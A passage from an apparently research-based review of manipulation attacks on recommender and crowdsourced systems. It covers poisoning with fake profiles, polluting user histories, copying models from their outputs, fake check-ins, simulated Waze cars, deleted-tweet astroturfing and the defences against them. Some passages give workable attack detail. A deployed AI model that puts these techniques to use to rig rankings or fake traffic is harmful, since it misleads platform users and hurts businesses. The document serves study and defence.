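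These attacks use few accounts, but the accounts are often a large share of the user base. Fifty fake users in MovieLens-100K equal 5.3% of the real users. The main comparison for UBA used 100 fake users, about 1.7% of the users in MovieLens-1M. At those shares, attacking a platform with a million users would take about 53,000 or 17,000 accounts, but the shares may not carry over to larger platforms. In the weekend-evening example, the attacker needs twenty ratings because the restaurant has forty genuine ones in that slice, whatever the size of the platform. For an attack on a narrow context, the number of genuine records in the slice may be a better guide to how large the attack must be than the number of users on the platform.

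None of these recent attacks ran on a live service. The researchers trained recommenders on public data, added fake profiles or gradients, and measured the resulting lists. Mao and colleagues warn that their results are not direct evidence about industrial platforms, where an attacker also has to get past registration limits, bot detection and checks on the timing of activity. They cite two older projects that did attack live services. By their account, Xing and colleagues injected false clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon through forged requests from users' browsers, and Yang and colleagues attacked sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp with optimized fake profiles. As Mao and colleagues describe them, neither project targeted a particular time, place or other situation.

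The recent attacks don't use time, weather or device as an input either, so the success rates above don't directly measure how well an attack aimed at one context would work. Attacks that do use these inputs aren't necessarily rare in the wider literature. Some of the data would have allowed a test, since Mao and colleagues note that MovieLens-1M and the Amazon books data include timestamps. Researchers could divide the records into weekend evenings and other times, aim fake ratings at one group, and measure the effect on both. The timestamps are imperfect for this because they record when someone entered a rating, which may be days after they watched the film or read the book.

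Time would also be the easiest context to attack, because the attacker doesn't have to falsify it. The attacker can submit ratings from the twenty accounts in the opening example on a Saturday evening, and the server will correctly label those ratings "Saturday evening".

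## Altering a user's recent history

Unlike fake profiles, profile pollution alters a real user's history. It works best against a sequential recommender, which predicts the next item from the order of the user's past actions:

$$i_u^{*} = \arg\max_{i} P(i_{m+1} = i \mid s_u),$$

where $s_u$ is the user's history of $m$ actions. The last few actions serve as the context for the prediction because they indicate what the user wants right now.

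Suppose someone opens a delivery app and taps on five Japanese restaurants, and an attacker adds a tap on a pizzeria. A simple sequential recommender might give the latest tap a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, and score each cuisine by its share of the total weight. Pizza gets 1/1.97, or 51%, and overtakes Japanese food if the false tap comes last, but gets only 1.6% if it comes first. A recommender that weighted all taps equally would give pizza 17% wherever the false tap was, or 0.5% if the user had 200 genuine taps instead of five.

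Real sequential models learn their weights from data, so an old action can still have a large effect if it is informative. They also learn which items tend to follow which. People often buy a phone case after a phone but seldom the reverse, so the effect of two false actions can depend on their order.

### Tests on YouTube, Google and Amazon

The best evidence from real platforms is old and comes from *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013), which tested "pollution attacks" on YouTube, Google search and Amazon. The attacks used cross-site request forgery, so the services recorded the forged requests as the user's own actions.

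YouTube recommended videos that people with similar viewing histories had enjoyed. The attacker looked for "seed" videos that would cause YouTube to recommend the target videos, and added the seeds to the user's history. One forged request registered a view, and another made it appear that the user had watched for a long time. The attack always worked on new accounts. For each of 100 popular channels, videos from the channel took both personalized places in the suggestion list in all 114 test viewings. The attack also worked for a video with only 68 views that the researchers had uploaded themselves.

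The attack was less reliable on accounts with long histories. Of 22 volunteers, 14 saw a target video next to each of the three videos they watched after the attack. Longer histories seemed to give some protection, but only ten volunteers shared theirs. One account with almost 3,500 earlier views still showed a target video nearly 80% of the time.

The Google tests are more informative about context, because Google adjusted its results both to the last few searches and to the user's whole search history. After searches for "inexpensive furniture" and "maternity clothes", it would favour pages about inexpensive maternity clothes for the next few searches. The attacker needed only one to three false searches to exploit the adjustment to recent searches. This improved the position of 44% of the target pages that were on the first page of results but not at the top, and moved 28% of those on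 the second or third page to the first. The attacker added 25 false searches to exploit the whole history, and Xing and colleagues counted only improvements that lasted through 20 further searches. The success rates were 17% for target pages on the first page and less than 1% for those on the second or third.

The attack on the whole history did worse than the one on recent searches, even though the researchers tried 25 random sets of search terms for each page and kept the best. The two Google tests used different pages, so the comparison isn't exact. On ten volunteers' real accounts, 97% of the successful attacks on recent searches still worked, compared with 78% of those on the whole history.

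Amazon based some of its recommendations on recently viewed products and the latest search term, which it kept in the user's browser. Xing and colleagues could make it recommend reasonably popular products of their choice. In all three cases, they measured what the services displayed, not whether this led to more clicks or purchases.

It is unclear which of these routes still work. Browsers have since restricted the cookies sent with requests from one site to another, which should stop many forged requests, but a service can exempt its own cookies. Later research doesn't settle the question because it mostly simulates the attack on public data and assumes that the attacker has malware on the user's device.

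### Copying a recommender from its answers

Xing and colleagues chose their false actions by reading about the services and experimenting. An attacker with a surrogate model can instead calculate which false actions will work best. In 2021, *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* showed how to build a surrogate from recommendation lists alone.

The attacker submits a random item as a user's history and receives a list of 100 recommendations. The attacker adds one of them to the history as the user's next action, submits the longer history, and repeats the process. The resulting sequences resemble real behaviour because the recommender learned from real users which items follow which. The attacker then trains the surrogate to rank the 100 items in the same order as the original recommender, and above other items chosen at random.

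With 5,000 such sequences, an average of 57% of the surrogate's top ten recommendations matched those of the original, compared with 45% for sequences of random items. The match ranged from 29% for one model on Amazon beauty products, where the data are much sparser, to 75% for another on MovieLens-1M. The attacker requests a new list after every action, so 5,000 MovieLens sequences of 200 actions each required about a million requests, which a real platform might well notice.

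To choose a false action, the attacker temporarily adds the target item to the end of the user's history and calculates how to change that item's vector so that the surrogate gives the target a higher score. The new vector usually doesn't match any real item, so the attacker tries the ten closest real items on the surrogate and keeps the best. The attack works even if the platform doesn't retrain its model, because the false actions become part of the context for the next prediction.

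In simulations, adding a few false actions to the end of a user's history greatly raised the target's ranking. The paper measured success with NDCG, a score that is 1 if the target is at the top of the list, 0.5 if it is third and 0 if it is outside the top ten. On MovieLens-1M, where the average history was 166 films, ten false actions raised the average score for target films of middling popularity from 0.03 to 0.88 on SASRec, a widely used sequential recommender. On the Steam data, two false actions raised the average for all targets from 0.07 to 0.38.

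These scores exaggerate what would happen on a real service. The test ranked each target against only 100 randomly chosen items instead of the whole catalogue. The attacker could also include the target among the false actions, as long as it didn't appear twice in a row. That tactic would fail on a service that doesn't recommend items the user has already viewed. YouTube had such a rule in 2013.

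### Estimating the effect of one insertion

False actions can also influence the next version of the model, if the platform trains on them. Finding the best false action by trial and error is then impractical, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to test each one. In MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users and 3,416 films, there are over 20 million ways to add one film to one history. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects without retraining.

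An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training record were different. A model finishes training when the average error over all $n$ histories is as low as it can get, which means that the gradients of the individual errors balance out. Replacing a history $x$ with a polluted history $x'$ upsets this balance. The model's parameters $\theta$ then move to a new optimum, and the shift is approximately

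$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla L(x') - \nabla L(x)\big].$$

$L$ is the average training error, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how sharply that error rises when the parameters move. The parameters shift less when the rise is sharper. The small term $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible.

The attacker wants to know what this shift does to the target item. Let $L_{\text{atk}}$ be an error that is low when the model gives the target a high probability. Leaving out the constant $1/n$, the influence of the replacement is

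$$I(x, x') = -\nabla L_{\text{atk}}^{\top}\,(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla L(x') - \nabla L(x)\big].$$

The attacker can compute all of this from the model trained on genuine data.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, the curvature $H + \lambda I$ is 2, and the gradient of the attack error is −3. If adding film A changes the training gradient by −0.4, its influence is −0.6, so it lowers the attack error and promotes the target. If adding film B changes the gradient by +0.5, its influence is +0.75, so it works against the target. The attacker should choose A, but Du and colleagues' selection rule takes the largest absolute value, which would be B. This may just be a notation error, since their attack promoted the targets in most tests.

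The INFAttack method calculates the influence of every possible item for one user, adds the best item to the end of that user's history, and repeats this until it has added the planned number of items. It then does the same for the next user. It ignores how changes to different users' histories affect each other, which keeps the calculation manageable.

Du and colleagues tested INFAttack on four sequential recommenders: NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker. They promoted 15 randomly chosen items and compared INFAttack with three other methods. RandomAlter adds the target and random items, SimAlter adds the target and items similar to it, and Replace chooses items by their gradients. The table shows the hit ratio for lists of ten on SASRec.

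| Data set | No attack | RandomAlter | SimAlter | Replace | INFAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 13.5% | 14.8% | 17.2% | 35.3% | 48.7% |
| Steam | 12.9% | 16.8% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 35.5% |
| Amazon Beauty | 10.3% | 16.8% | 29.2% | 32.5% | 43.2% |
| LastFM | 16.4% | 16.8% | 23.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| MovieLens-20M | 17.3% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 22.6% | 32.0% |

INFAttack also had the highest hit ratio on the other three models, except on Locker with LastFM, where it tied with Replace. Some of the gains were small. On BERT4Rec with MovieLens-20M, for example, the hit ratio was 15.7% without an attack, 18.1% with Replace and 20.0% with INFAttack.

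The figures in the "No attack" column are too high for rankings of the full catalogue. With ten places among 3,416 films, a randomly chosen film would have an average hit ratio of 0.3%, not 13.5%. With ten places among 101 items, the ratio would be about 10%. The two papers' scores before the attack are also almost identical, so Du and colleagues probably ranked each target against 100 sampled items, as the 2021 tests did. If so, 48.7% isn't the share of users who would see the film on a real service.

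INFAttack also did little for unpopular items, although Du and colleagues describe it as effective for them. For the least popular fifth of items, NDCG stayed below 0.02 in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and data set. The exception was SASRec on MovieLens-1M, where NDCG rose from 0.01 to 0.12. In the 2021 tests, ten false actions in the live context raised it to 0.76 for the same model and group of films. That attack added five times as many actions, but it also changed the context directly, whereas a change to the training data is diluted by all the genuine histories.

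The least realistic assumption is that the attacker knows the model and all the training data and can add one or two items to every user's history. On Steam, the attacker would have to alter 334,289 real accounts before the platform trains its model.

In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that influence estimates become less accurate for deeper models and that earlier attacks have to change too many histories. Their method, CREAT, replaces a few actions in some of the histories with the target item. It uses reinforcement learning to choose where to put the target. Training rewards it for placing the target among dissimilar items, so the recommender learns to associate the target with a wider range of interests, and penalizes it if the altered history differs too much from the original.

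### Teaching the model false sequences

An attacker who can't reach real accounts can register fake ones and fill them with sequences that include the target item. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this to promote the target while keeping the items users like among their recommendations, so that the platform doesn't notice a loss of accuracy. Earlier attacks aimed only to promote the target. They trained the surrogate to rank it above each user's favourites, which pushed the favourites down.

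Zhao and colleagues instead train the surrogate to give the target $t$ the same score as the items $i$ in each user's top list $\Gamma_u$, by minimizing

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} (\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{ut})^2 ,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted preference. If a favourite has a score of 0.9 and the target 0.1, this term pulls both towards 0.5, so by itself it would still harm the favourite. But the surrogate also trains on the ordinary recommendation error, which pushes the favourite back up, and the target's score follows. Another term moves the target's vector closer to the favourites and away from other items. The platform never trains on any of these terms. They only affect the fake sequences that the surrogate generates.

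The surrogate generates a fake sequence by starting with a random item and repeatedly choosing the next one from its own recommendations. Because it has learned to favour the target, it tends to choose the target again and again. This looks suspicious and also links the target to few other items. Zhao and colleagues therefore score each candidate sequence by

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{average predicted preference} \;+\; \lambda\times\text{average distance between items},$$

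and build the sequence that scores highest. A moderate $\lambda$ links the target to many different items. If $\lambda$ is too large, the sequence contains so many unrelated items that the recommender no longer learns when to recommend the target.

The tests used Amazon data on beauty products, sports goods and toys, with one unpopular target product in each. The attacker added one fake user for every hundred real ones and had access to a tenth of the real interactions. On SASRec, the attack put the target in 4.3% of top-ten lists for beauty, 5.9% for sports and 4.7% for toys, compared with 3.5%, 3.0% and 4.3% for the best earlier attacks. In top-twenty lists for toys, an earlier method called SSL-attack did better, reaching 8.1% compared with 7.3%.

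Diversity seems to have helped with some datasets, but not clearly with all. In a version of the attack that built its sequences one item at a time, adding diversity raised the hit ratio on SASRec from 3.3% to 4.0% for beauty and from 4.6% to 5.5% for sports. For toys, the hit ratio was 4.1% without diversity, but the paper gives both 4.0% and 4.4% for the full attack, so it isn't clear whether diversity helped.

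The evidence for the second goal is mixed. On beauty products with CL4SRec, another sequential recommender, SSL-attack cut the share of users whose next item was in the top ten from 7.6% to 3.7%, while the new attack cut it only to 7.3%. On SASRec, though, all the attacks reduced accuracy only slightly, and for sports and toys SSL-attack preserved it slightly better than the strongest version of the new attack.

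For toys, 1% of the users is 194 fake accounts. Creating them is far easier than gaining access to every real account, but the attack isn't aimed at any particular recent context. An attacker could probably aim it by always placing the target item after the same kind of action, for example a sauce after several packets of noodles.

### What limits the attack

False actions in the live context lose their effect as the user does other things. In the delivery example, the pizzeria's share falls from 51% to about 6% after three more genuine taps on Japanese restaurants. An attacker therefore has to add the false action shortly before the user looks at the recommendations, or keep adding new ones. Some services also use older activity. Xing and colleagues found that YouTube still used videos that volunteers had watched two weeks earlier, though they didn't test how long their attack's effect lasted.

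Platforms can also ignore actions that look implausible. In 2013, Google flagged accounts that sent more than about 50 searches a minute, and YouTube based its recommendations only on videos that users had watched for a long time. The forged request that reported a long viewing got around YouTube's rule. False actions chosen with a surrogate may be easier to spot, because an item whose vector is close to the ideal one may not be one the user would plausibly click on. Zhang (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, argues that modern defences easily detect such histories, and proposes choosing items that real users tend to combine. A strict filter would also discard some genuine actions, because people share accounts and buy presents.

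Access is probably the biggest limit on these attacks, because forged requests and malware reach only some users. An attacker with malware on a person's phone can probably make more money by stealing passwords than by promoting a restaurant.

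## False locations and coordinated timing

Place recommenders suggest restaurants, shops and sights. They learn mainly from check-ins, which record where a user was and when. Some apps let people check in by tapping a button, and others infer visits from the phone's position. An attacker can invent check-ins without malware or access to anyone else's account, because the server often has to rely on the position each phone reports.

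### What a false check-in changes

*A Survey on Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic data as a list of each user's check-ins, along with the coordinates and a description of each place. Some recommenders use these data to suggest places the user may like in general. Others use the order of the visits to predict where the user will go next.

A false check-in makes a place look more popular. If the same account checked in somewhere else shortly before, the false check-in also suggests that people go from the first place to the second. False check-ins can also distort the recommender's data about who visits a place. For example, if fake accounts that otherwise check in at museums and hotels all check in at a pizzeria, the recommender may start suggesting the pizzeria to tourists. A false check-in on a real person's account could make the recommender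 infer the wrong usual area for that person and suggest places in the wrong part of town.

Suppose that an app has recorded these trips between a cinema, a ramen bar and a pizzeria:

| From | To cinema | To ramen bar | To pizzeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | – | 12 | 8 |
| Ramen bar | 15 | – | 5 |
| Pizzeria | 10 | 10 | – |

A very simple recommender could estimate the chance that someone at place $i$ goes to place $j$ next as

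$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded trips from $i$ to $j$. After the cinema, the ramen bar gets 12/20, or 60%, and the pizzeria 40%. The pizzeria's owner now uses five fake accounts, each of which checks in at the cinema and then at the pizzeria. The pizzeria's share rises to 13/25, or 52%, so the app recommends it first to people leaving the cinema. The other two rows stay the same. Five false trips are enough because, as in a small context slice, there are few genuine records to outweigh.

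Distance makes the attack harder. Suppose the app multiplies each share by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance in kilometres, and the ramen bar is 0.2 km from the cinema and the pizzeria 1 km. The ramen bar stays ahead after five false trips, because $12e^{-0.2} \approx 9.8$ and $13e^{-1} \approx 4.8$. The owner would need 19 false trips to overtake the ramen bar. A recommender that learns from its data how far people will travel to each place might be easier to fool, because the false trips would also make people seem willing to walk farther to the pizzeria.

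### What researchers have tested on place data

Security has received little attention in this field, making up about 8% of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' survey, compared with over 75% for recommendation models. Some of the attacks they describe come from general recommendation research and don't depend on anyone's location. FedRecAttack uploads manipulated gradients from malicious accounts to a federated recommender, and another attack uses the same route to promote products.

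LOKI is the only poisoning attack that the survey describes as aimed at place recommendation. It uses reinforcement learning to plan the behaviour of fake users, and trains on a simulator to avoid retraining a recommender after every attempt. According to the survey, LOKI outperformed earlier attacks on a range of place data sets.

Another attack in the survey concerns privacy. The attacker in *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation* (2024) tries to work out which places a user has visited, and doesn't alter the recommendations. The paper used about 2.1 million check-ins in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago from two location-sharing services, Foursquare and Weeplace.

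*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) describes an attack that uses false movements. Under local differential privacy, each phone randomly distorts its data before sending them, so that the collector can estimate which routes are common without learning anyone's true route. The attacker adds fake users whose reports make certain movements look common, such as trips from the cinema to the pizzeria. To avoid suspicion, the attacker varies the length of the false routes and limits how many fake users submit the same one. The attack manipulates movement statistics, but a recommender that used them would inherit the error.

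### A thousand simulated cars on Waze

The most direct evidence about false positions on a live service comes from Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of its users' phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested whether Sybil devices, which are programs that a server wrongly treats as separate phones, could deceive Waze. The researchers chose empty roads, usually worked between 2 and 5 a.m., and constantly scanned for nearby Waze users. They stopped two traffic tests because a real user came near.

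They began with emulators, programs that run a phone's software on a computer and let the operator choose the phone's position. A single emulated phone could report a false accident, police car or road closure at any of more than 50 locations. Each report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there", and an attacker could keep it there by sending another simulated car to confirm it. Google Maps, which takes some of its reports from Waze, also displayed the false accidents and construction sites.

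A single slow car could also create a false traffic jam if no other Waze users were on the road. On a highway with a 65 mph speed limit, Waze displayed a jam when the measured speed fell below 40 mph. The threshold was 20 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit and 15 mph on one with a 25 mph limit. Wang and colleagues got consistent results on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia.

On a busier road, the attacker has to outvote real drivers. Wang and colleagues mixed slow and fast simulated cars in different proportions and inferred how Waze combined their speeds:

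$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}}\,N_{\text{maj}} + S_{\text{avg}}\,N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose three real drivers travel at 65 mph and two simulated cars at 15 mph. The plain average is 45 mph, but the formula gives 57 mph. With four simulated cars, the average falls to 36 mph and the formula gives 24 mph. This rule probably helps Waze ignore an occasional parked car, but it gives extra influence to an attacker who can form a majority.

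The attacker can keep a false traffic jam on the map by repeatedly sending simulated cars along the road. In a 50-minute test, three slow simulated cars passed every ten minutes, while two fast ones represented honest drivers. The jam stayed on the map throughout.

Emulators need so much computing power that a laptop could run only ten at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore studied how the app communicates with Waze's server and wrote small programs that imitate the app. An ordinary server ran 1,000 of these programs using 2% of its processor capacity. They sent all the simulated cars along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. A jam appeared on the map within five minutes and lasted until the end of the test, even though every car used the same internet address.

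Waze also routed a test user around a false jam. The experiments therefore changed both the live map and the app's choice of route, but because of the precautions, they probably didn't delay any real drivers.

Wang and colleagues had trouble reaching the Waze team and eventually did so through a contact at Google, which owns Waze. They had also found that simulated cars could follow a real person around, because the app displayed the positions of nearby users. In April 2016, Waze released a version that sent a user's position only while the user was driving, and hid where each trip began and ended. The researchers estimated that this cut the position data from a typical user to about a tenth. Waze's documentation presented the changes as a way to save energy. The changes made it harder to track people but did not stop simulated cars, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the problem still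 lacked a practical solution. Waze may have improved its defences in the decade since.

The researchers found that the same method worked on Foursquare, where scripted phones could submit large numbers of check-ins at a venue nobody had visited. They did not measure the effect on Foursquare's recommendations. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) had already demonstrated a fake-device attack on a location-based service, and concluded that it required few resources and could affect large communities.

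### Short bursts and fake trends

Simulated cars have to arrive close together because a traffic map shows traffic from the last few minutes. Lists of trending topics work in a similar way. Suppose a list ranks phrases by how often people in a region mentioned them in the past five minutes. If 10,000 people each mention a phrase once, spread evenly over a day, it gets about 35 mentions every five minutes. An attacker with 600 accounts can beat this by posting once from each account in the same minute. Spreading those posts over the day would produce only about two mentions every five minutes.

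*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019; peer-reviewed version 2021) documented attacks of this kind on Twitter (now X). "Astroturfing" means faking popular support. Hundreds of accounts posted the same target phrase at almost the same moment, each with a few random words from a Turkish dictionary, and usually deleted their posts within ten minutes. Twitter updated its trends every five minutes but did not check whether the posts still existed. In 71% of the cases where the researchers could compare the times, the attackers had deleted all their posts before the phrase reached the trends list. Anyone who clicked on the trend then saw no sign of the attack, and the attackers' client could be the first to post under it.

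The researchers collected Turkish trends from 2013 onwards and a 1% sample of all tweets, which included deletion notices. They also registered an account with a "free followers" scheme that they suspected of supplying accounts for the attacks. The account soon began posting and deleting tweets by itself, 563 of them in six months. To find other attacks, they looked for trends with at least four deleted random-word tweets in the sample, equivalent to about 400 on all of Twitter, and where more than 45% of all random-word tweets about the trend had been deleted. On a test set of hand-labelled trends, this rule found 98.9% of the fakes and raised no false alarms.

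Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule identified 32,895 attacked trends and about 108,000 accounts. The attacks concentrated on the top of the list. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47.5% of the top five in Turkey on an average day, and 68.4% four days before the rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election. They also made up about a fifth of the top ten worldwide. Fake trends typically reached the list about five minutes after the posts that promoted them, compared with about an hour for other trends.

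The attackers may also have chosen the time of day. Most fake trends entered the list at night, while most other trends entered in the morning. Elmas and colleagues suggest the attackers may have wanted to avoid competing with the morning's news or to reach people who browse at night, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

These results come from real attacks and measure what Twitter displayed. It is less clear how much the fake trends influenced people. One promoted a café in the city of Samsun, and only the fake accounts seem to have tweeted about it. Another, a slogan telling Syrians to leave Turkey, caused a national controversy. Several academic studies later treated it as spontaneous public opinion, because the tweets that started it had disappeared.

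The researchers reported the problem to Twitter in 2019 and 2020. In a follow-up, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, Elmas (2023) found that the attacks had continued and counted about 212,000 accounts in total. The average share of fake trends in the Turkish top five fell to 21% in 2020, rose to 30% for most of 2021, and dropped to 10% in March 2022 after Twitter disabled thousands of accounts. It was back at 20% by November 2022, and in April 2023 it ranged from 9% at weekends to 35%.

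Removing accounts didn't work for long because the attackers had others in reserve. Of the accounts that still existed in February 2023, 65% were more than a year old when they joined their first attack. Elmas and colleagues had proposed changing the ranking instead, so that each deleted tweet would count heavily against a trend. This should make quick deletion pointless, but attackers could still post a burst of tweets and leave them up.

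The blue News article *4.8 stars and still disappointed?* reports that criminal gangs post a dozen fake one-star reviews of a local business on Google overnight, then demand money to remove them. The article gives no figures for how the reviews affect the business's search ranking or income.

### Checking whether a visit took place

Some services now use physical visits as protection against fake reviews. In September 2025, Alibaba's map app Amap launched Street Stars, a ranking of restaurants, hotels and attractions. According to *高德扫街榜一周年* (饶, 2026), an article on the news site of Alibaba's rival Tencent, the ranking depends mainly on how many people navigate to a place, how long they stay, how often they return and how far they travel. *比起千篇一律的好评，高德扫街榜的“脚”才是硬核裁判* (DoNews, 2026), a promotional column, quotes Amap's chief executive as saying that reviews can be generated but footsteps can't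 be faked. Amap also gives awards for particular times of day, such as one for the restaurant that attracts the most travel between 5 and 10 a.m. An attacker who wanted that award would need to fake trips only during those hours.

The Waze experiments give reason to doubt the chief executive's claim, because a program can report a journey nobody made. Amap may be much better at recognizing simulated phones than Waze was, and there seems to be no public evidence that false trips have changed its ranking. Real trips can also be misleading, because, as critics cited in the Tencent article point out, tourists need navigation to find a restaurant that its regular customers can find without it.

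Amap also uses trips to assess reviews. In October 2026, the car blogger Han Lu complained that before his restaurant had even opened, it had received bad reviews on several platforms from people who claimed to have eaten there. IT之家's *高德回应“店铺未开业先收差评*, from a Chinese technology site, reports that Amap removed the false reviews. Amap said that it gives more weight to reviews from users who navigated to the place, and that only verified reviews affect the place's score. A week later, 网易's *恶意差评”风波后，实测高德等平台不到店仍能随意发假评* (2026), from the portal NetEase, reported that people could still post fake reviews on Amap and other platforms without a visit. Both reports may be right, since a review can be visible without affecting the score, but a bad one could still put customers off.

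A service can compare a reported position with evidence from the network. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether a supposed driver's internet address belongs to a mobile phone company. This might have exposed their 1,000 simulated cars, which all shared one server's address. But they note that an attacker could get around this by sending the traffic through a mobile data plan, and the address shows only roughly where a phone is. Phone masts could confirm positions more precisely, though Wang and colleagues consider the necessary equipment changes impractical on a large scale. Such a check would also give the service or the phone company another record of people's movements.

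In device attestation, a phone's security hardware signs a message confirming that a request comes from a genuine device and an unmodified app. This should stop most simple scripts and emulators, but a genuine phone can still report a false position if someone feeds it false satellite signals. Attackers can also buy real phones. *Thu giữ hơn 26.000 điện thoại, 34 tỷ đồng tiền mặt*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that Chinese police seized more than 26,000 phones that a group had used to fake viewers and comments for online sales broadcasts. Attestation can also shut out honest people with old or modified phones, and if it reveals a stable device identifier, the service can link accounts that a person wanted to keep separate.

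Wang and colleagues propose detecting simulated phones by checking which phones have been physically near each other. When two Waze users are close together, the server has one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and the other confirms that it is nearby by sending the code back to the server. In tests on a highway, this worked 98% of the time at distances below 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Over time, these checks build a network of links between phones that have been near each other. A simulated phone is never physically near another phone, so it can connect to honest users only through real phones that the attacker carries around. An algorithm starts from a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi networks, and gives low scores to phones that it can reach only through a few such connections.

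The researchers tested this detection method only in a simulation, with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fake phones. When the attacker had one real phone to connect the fakes to the network, the method ranked a randomly chosen fake below a randomly chosen honest user more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones that had met honest users to reduce this to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The seizure in China suggests that some groups could afford that many phones, but they would also have to take them out on the road. The method would also reduce users' privacy considerably, because the server would keep a record of who had been near whom.

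Checking whether travel is physically possible is simpler. The service divides the distance between two reported positions by the time between them and rejects impossible speeds. The accounts behind the fake Turkish trends attached false locations to their tweets, and this check would have caught many of them. Among 384 accounts that tweeted from at least two places, the average distance covered in a week was 24,582 km, which would require travelling at 146 km/h without stopping. The check can produce false alarms when two people share an account.

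A careful attacker can avoid impossible speeds. Wang and colleagues used a route planner and typical traffic speeds to generate realistic drives through Los Angeles for one of their simulated phones. An account with only one false check-in has no earlier position to compare it with. A false trip of 1 km from the cinema to the pizzeria looks normal if the check-ins are 15 minutes apart. Speed checks also don't help when the place itself is false. Patringenaru (2017), in *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, reports that researchers at the University of California San Diego and Google analysed more than 100,000 fraudulent business listings, and that their work helped Google to reduce such listings by 70%.

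Stronger proof of a visit usually means collecting more personal information. According to blue News, Italy began requiring evidence such as a receipt for reviews in April 2026, and a receipt can reveal what someone bought and how they paid. TechNode's *alibaba challenges meituan with amap street stars* (2025) reports that Amap's ranking also draws on Sesame Credit, a scoring system run by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, which connects restaurant reviews to a person's credit record. To check whether a user's trip was possible, the service must keep a history of that user's positions. Local differential privacy, in which each phone distorts its route before sending it, would avoid much of this, but the service could no longer tell whether a particular trip was possible.

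## Corrupting the context or feedback of a system that learns online

A place recommender can learn from check-ins about a restaurant it never recommended, but a contextual bandit learns only about the options it chooses. An attacker who falsifies the bandit's context or feedback can therefore influence both what it shows now and what data it collects later.

### A news page that learns from clicks

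Ma and colleagues use a news website as their example. When a visitor arrives, the site has a context vector $x$, a list of numbers describing that visitor. Bandit researchers use "context" loosely, so the list can include lasting attributes such as age as well as the visitor's location and recent reading. The site shows one of $K$ articles and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. It has to try articles with uncertain click rates now and then, because always showing the one with the best record so far might mean missing a better new one.

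In the most widely studied version, the chance of a click is a weighted sum of the context, $\langle \theta_a, x\rangle$, with a separate list of weights $\theta_a$ for each article $a$. The site estimates the weights from the earlier visitors who saw that article:

$$V_a = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} \sum_i r_i x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ and $r_i$ are the context and reward of the $i$-th such visitor, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the estimates stable when there are few data. The site then shows the article with the highest score:

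$$a = \arg\max_a \Big[ \langle \hat\theta_a, x\rangle + \alpha_a \sqrt{x^{\top} V_a^{-1} x}\, \Big].$$

The first term is the estimated chance of a click. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the article, and $\alpha_a$ scales this bonus. LinUCB is the best-known algorithm that uses this linear upper-confidence rule.

Suppose all visitors are alike, so that every context is the number 1, and that $\lambda$ and $\alpha_a$ are also 1. An old article with 30 clicks from 99 visitors has an estimate of 30/100 = 0.30 and a bonus of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$, so it scores 0.40. A new article that three visitors have seen and none has clicked has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.50$, so it scores 0.50 and the site shows it. After three more visitors ignore it, its score drops to 0.38 and the site goes back to the old article.

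False rewards affect only the first term of the score, and only after the site has updated its estimates. False contexts can affect both terms and can change the current choice as well as later ones.

### Which choices are easiest to change

Suppose the context has two numbers, a visitor's interest in politics and in sport. The weights are (0.6, 0.2) for article A and (0.3, 0.6) for article B, and both articles have had so many visitors that the bonus is negligible. For a visitor with context (0.6, 0.4), A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.42, so the site shows A. How far would an attacker have to shift the context to make the site show B?

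The quickest way to close the gap is to move the context directly against the difference between the two lists of weights, which is (0.3, −0.4). This difference has length 0.5, so a shift of length $s$ closes the gap by at most $0.5s$. The smallest shift that produces a tie is

$$s = \frac{\text{gap}}{\lVert \theta_A - \theta_B \rVert} = \frac{0.02}{0.5} = 0.04 .$$

The 0.04 shift moves the context to (0.576, 0.432), where both articles score 0.432. A slightly longer shift in the same direction makes the site show B.

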